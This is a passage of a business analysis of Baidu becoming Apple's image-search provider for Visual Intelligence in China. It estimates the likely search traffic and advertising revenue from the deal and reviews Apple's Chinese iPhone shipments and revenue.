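Baidu seems to count AI-native marketing, which includes AI agents and digital presenters for advertisers, as both advertising and AI revenue. A year earlier it had grown by 262%, and Baidu called it a second source of growth. Most of the AI revenue now comes from renting out computing power, and picture searches on iPhones would hardly affect that business.

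Baidu's app is also losing users. It had 604 million monthly users in September, down from 708 million a year before. Being the default in Visual Intelligence would let Baidu reach people who have stopped using its app or never used it.

More searches do not necessarily bring more advertising, however. Baidu attributes the fall in AI-native marketing partly to competition and partly to its decision to put users' experience ahead of short-term revenue while it moves to AI search. Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* reports that about 70% of Baidu's mobile result pages contained AI-generated or model-prioritised content in October 2025. So even if Baidu were supplying full AI search to iPhones, it might earn little from it at first.

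Baidu could also use the pictures that users submit to improve its image search if its terms with Apple, which are not public, allow it.

Neither Apple nor Baidu has said which company pays the other, if either does, and the July reports did not mention money. The obvious comparison is Apple's browser, Safari, where Baidu has long been the default search engine in mainland China, though users can switch to another. Elsewhere Google pays for that position, and it paid $20 billion for 2022, according to American court documents. Baidu could share advertising revenue with Apple under a similar but much smaller arrangement for Visual Intelligence. It has about $41 billion in cash and investments, so it could afford to pay. But picture matches may bring in so little advertising that the companies agreed on no payment.

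Baidu's work for Samsung was closer to what the July reports described. In January 2024 Samsung built ERNIE into the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 to summarise and translate notes. Baidu also supported Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen. Samsung therefore used Baidu for both a language model and search, whereas Alibaba provides the language model on the iPhone.

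The iPhone has far more users in China than Samsung's phones do. *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, puts Apple's share of Chinese phone shipments in the third quarter at 17.8%. Samsung is not among the six companies it lists, and all companies outside those six had a combined 3.5%. Baidu can tell other phone makers that Apple chose its image search, but they will also notice that Apple chose Qwen for the harder work.

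### How much traffic the iPhone could bring

Apple and Baidu have not published any usage figures, so a rough estimate needs three assumptions:

- **Eligible iPhones: 80 million.** IDC's figures imply that Apple shipped about 10.3 million iPhones in China in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would have shipped about 124 million in the twelve quarters after the iPhone 15 Pro came out. The assumption is that 65% of these are supported models still in use in the mainland.
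- **Owners who use Search in a given month: 5%.** This is a guess.
- **Searches per user per month: 10.** This is also a guess.

Multiplying 80 million by 5% gives 4 million users, and 10 searches each makes 40 million searches a month.

| Case | Eligible iPhones | Owners using Search | Searches per user | Searches a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate | 80 million | 5% | 10 | 40 million |
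| More eligible phones | 120 million | 5% | 10 | 60 million |
| More owners use it | 80 million | 20% | 10 | 160 million |
| Users search more often | 80 million | 5% | 30 | 120 million |
| All three | 120 million | 20% | 30 | 720 million |

The share of owners is the least certain number and could easily be 1%, which would cut the estimate to 8 million searches. The table also assumes that everyone keeps Baidu as the default. 爱范儿's testers hoped that Taobao and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu would adapt their apps for Visual Intelligence, which would make them strong competitors to Baidu when people photograph products. If a quarter of searches went to other apps, the starting estimate would fall to 30 million.

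If each of the Baidu app's 604 million monthly users made one search a day, they would make about 18 billion searches a month. The iPhone would add 0.2% to that total in the starting estimate and 4% in the highest case.

Baidu's advertising revenue comes to about 20 yuan per app user per quarter. That figure is high for someone who only searches with pictures, because it includes all of Baidu's advertising. Even at that rate, 4 million iPhone users would bring in only 80 million yuan a quarter, or 0.7% of Baidu's advertising revenue. That revenue fell by about 3.4 billion yuan in the past year. In the highest case, 24 million users would bring in about 480 million yuan, roughly a seventh of that loss.

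At 80 million yuan a quarter, the deal would bring in about $48 million a year in revenue. On 15 July, Baidu's market value rose by more than twelve times that amount. Investors may have expected Baidu to do more than match pictures, but its shares rose less than the Chinese index, so they may simply have risen with the wider market.

### What Apple may gain

MacRumors reported that iPhone shipments in China rose 24.4% in the second quarter of 2026, making Apple the fastest-growing brand in a shrinking market. Shipments grew even though none of these phones had Apple Intelligence features when their owners bought them.

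The growth weakens the claim but does not disprove it, because Apple might have sold even more phones with Apple Intelligence. It also shows that many buyers did not consider the features essential.

The third quarter was weaker. IDC estimates that Apple's shipments fell 4.3%, but the whole market fell 15.4%, to 57.9 million phones, so Apple's share rose from 15.8% to 17.8%. IDC blames the market's fall on expensive memory chips that pushed up phone prices. Two other firms estimate smaller falls in the market. Counterpoint put the fall at 10% and Apple's share at 19.5%, according to 金融界's *中国智能手机三季度出货量降10%，创2012年以来同期新低，华为、苹果居份额前二* (2026). Omdia put the fall at 12%, according to Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013* (2026).

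Apple's own decline has a simple explanation unrelated to AI. Its new phones sold better than expected, but it released fewer new models than usual, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). Apple had also changed its release schedule, and its September quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026).

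Apple's revenue figures are more encouraging. In the quarter to 26 September, revenue in Greater China rose 21% to $17.54 billion, although analysts had expected more. Apple (2026) reported total revenue of $114.5 billion, up 12%. Outside Greater China, revenue grew about 10%, roughly half as fast as in the region where most customers lacked Apple Intelligence. Greater China also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, and its revenue figure covers everything Apple sells, so it is only a rough guide to mainland iPhone sales.

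The usual reply is that Chinese rivals already offered such tools, and that Apple was growing despite a real disadvantage. Huawei, the best example, led the market in the third quarter with shipments of 12.2 million phones, 17.3% more than a year earlier. If buyers were leaving Apple for phones with better AI, one would expect them to choose Huawei.

But OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Honor also sell phones with AI features, and their shipments fell by between 17.6% and 24.9%, much more than Apple's. If AI features determined sales, these companies should have done better. IDC credits Huawei's growth to a broad range of phones and relatively small price increases. AI may still have helped Huawei, but price seems to have mattered more that quarter.

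Apple Intelligence may also raise iPhone sales less than investors hoped in July. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or a later supported model will get it as a free update, so only people with unsupported phones need to buy a new one to use it. Few of them are likely to buy one for a picture search that Baidu's own app already offers. Live translation and a Siri that can pass questions to Qwen are better reasons to upgrade, and Siri AI might be a stronger one if Apple ever releases it in mainland China.

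Apple also hopes to earn money from AI directly. On the November earnings call, chief executive John Ternus said that features that rely on large models on servers, such as Siri AI, would come with a basic allowance and that heavy users would pay for more, according to 爱范儿. Apple has little to charge for in the first mainland release, because its own part runs on the phone.
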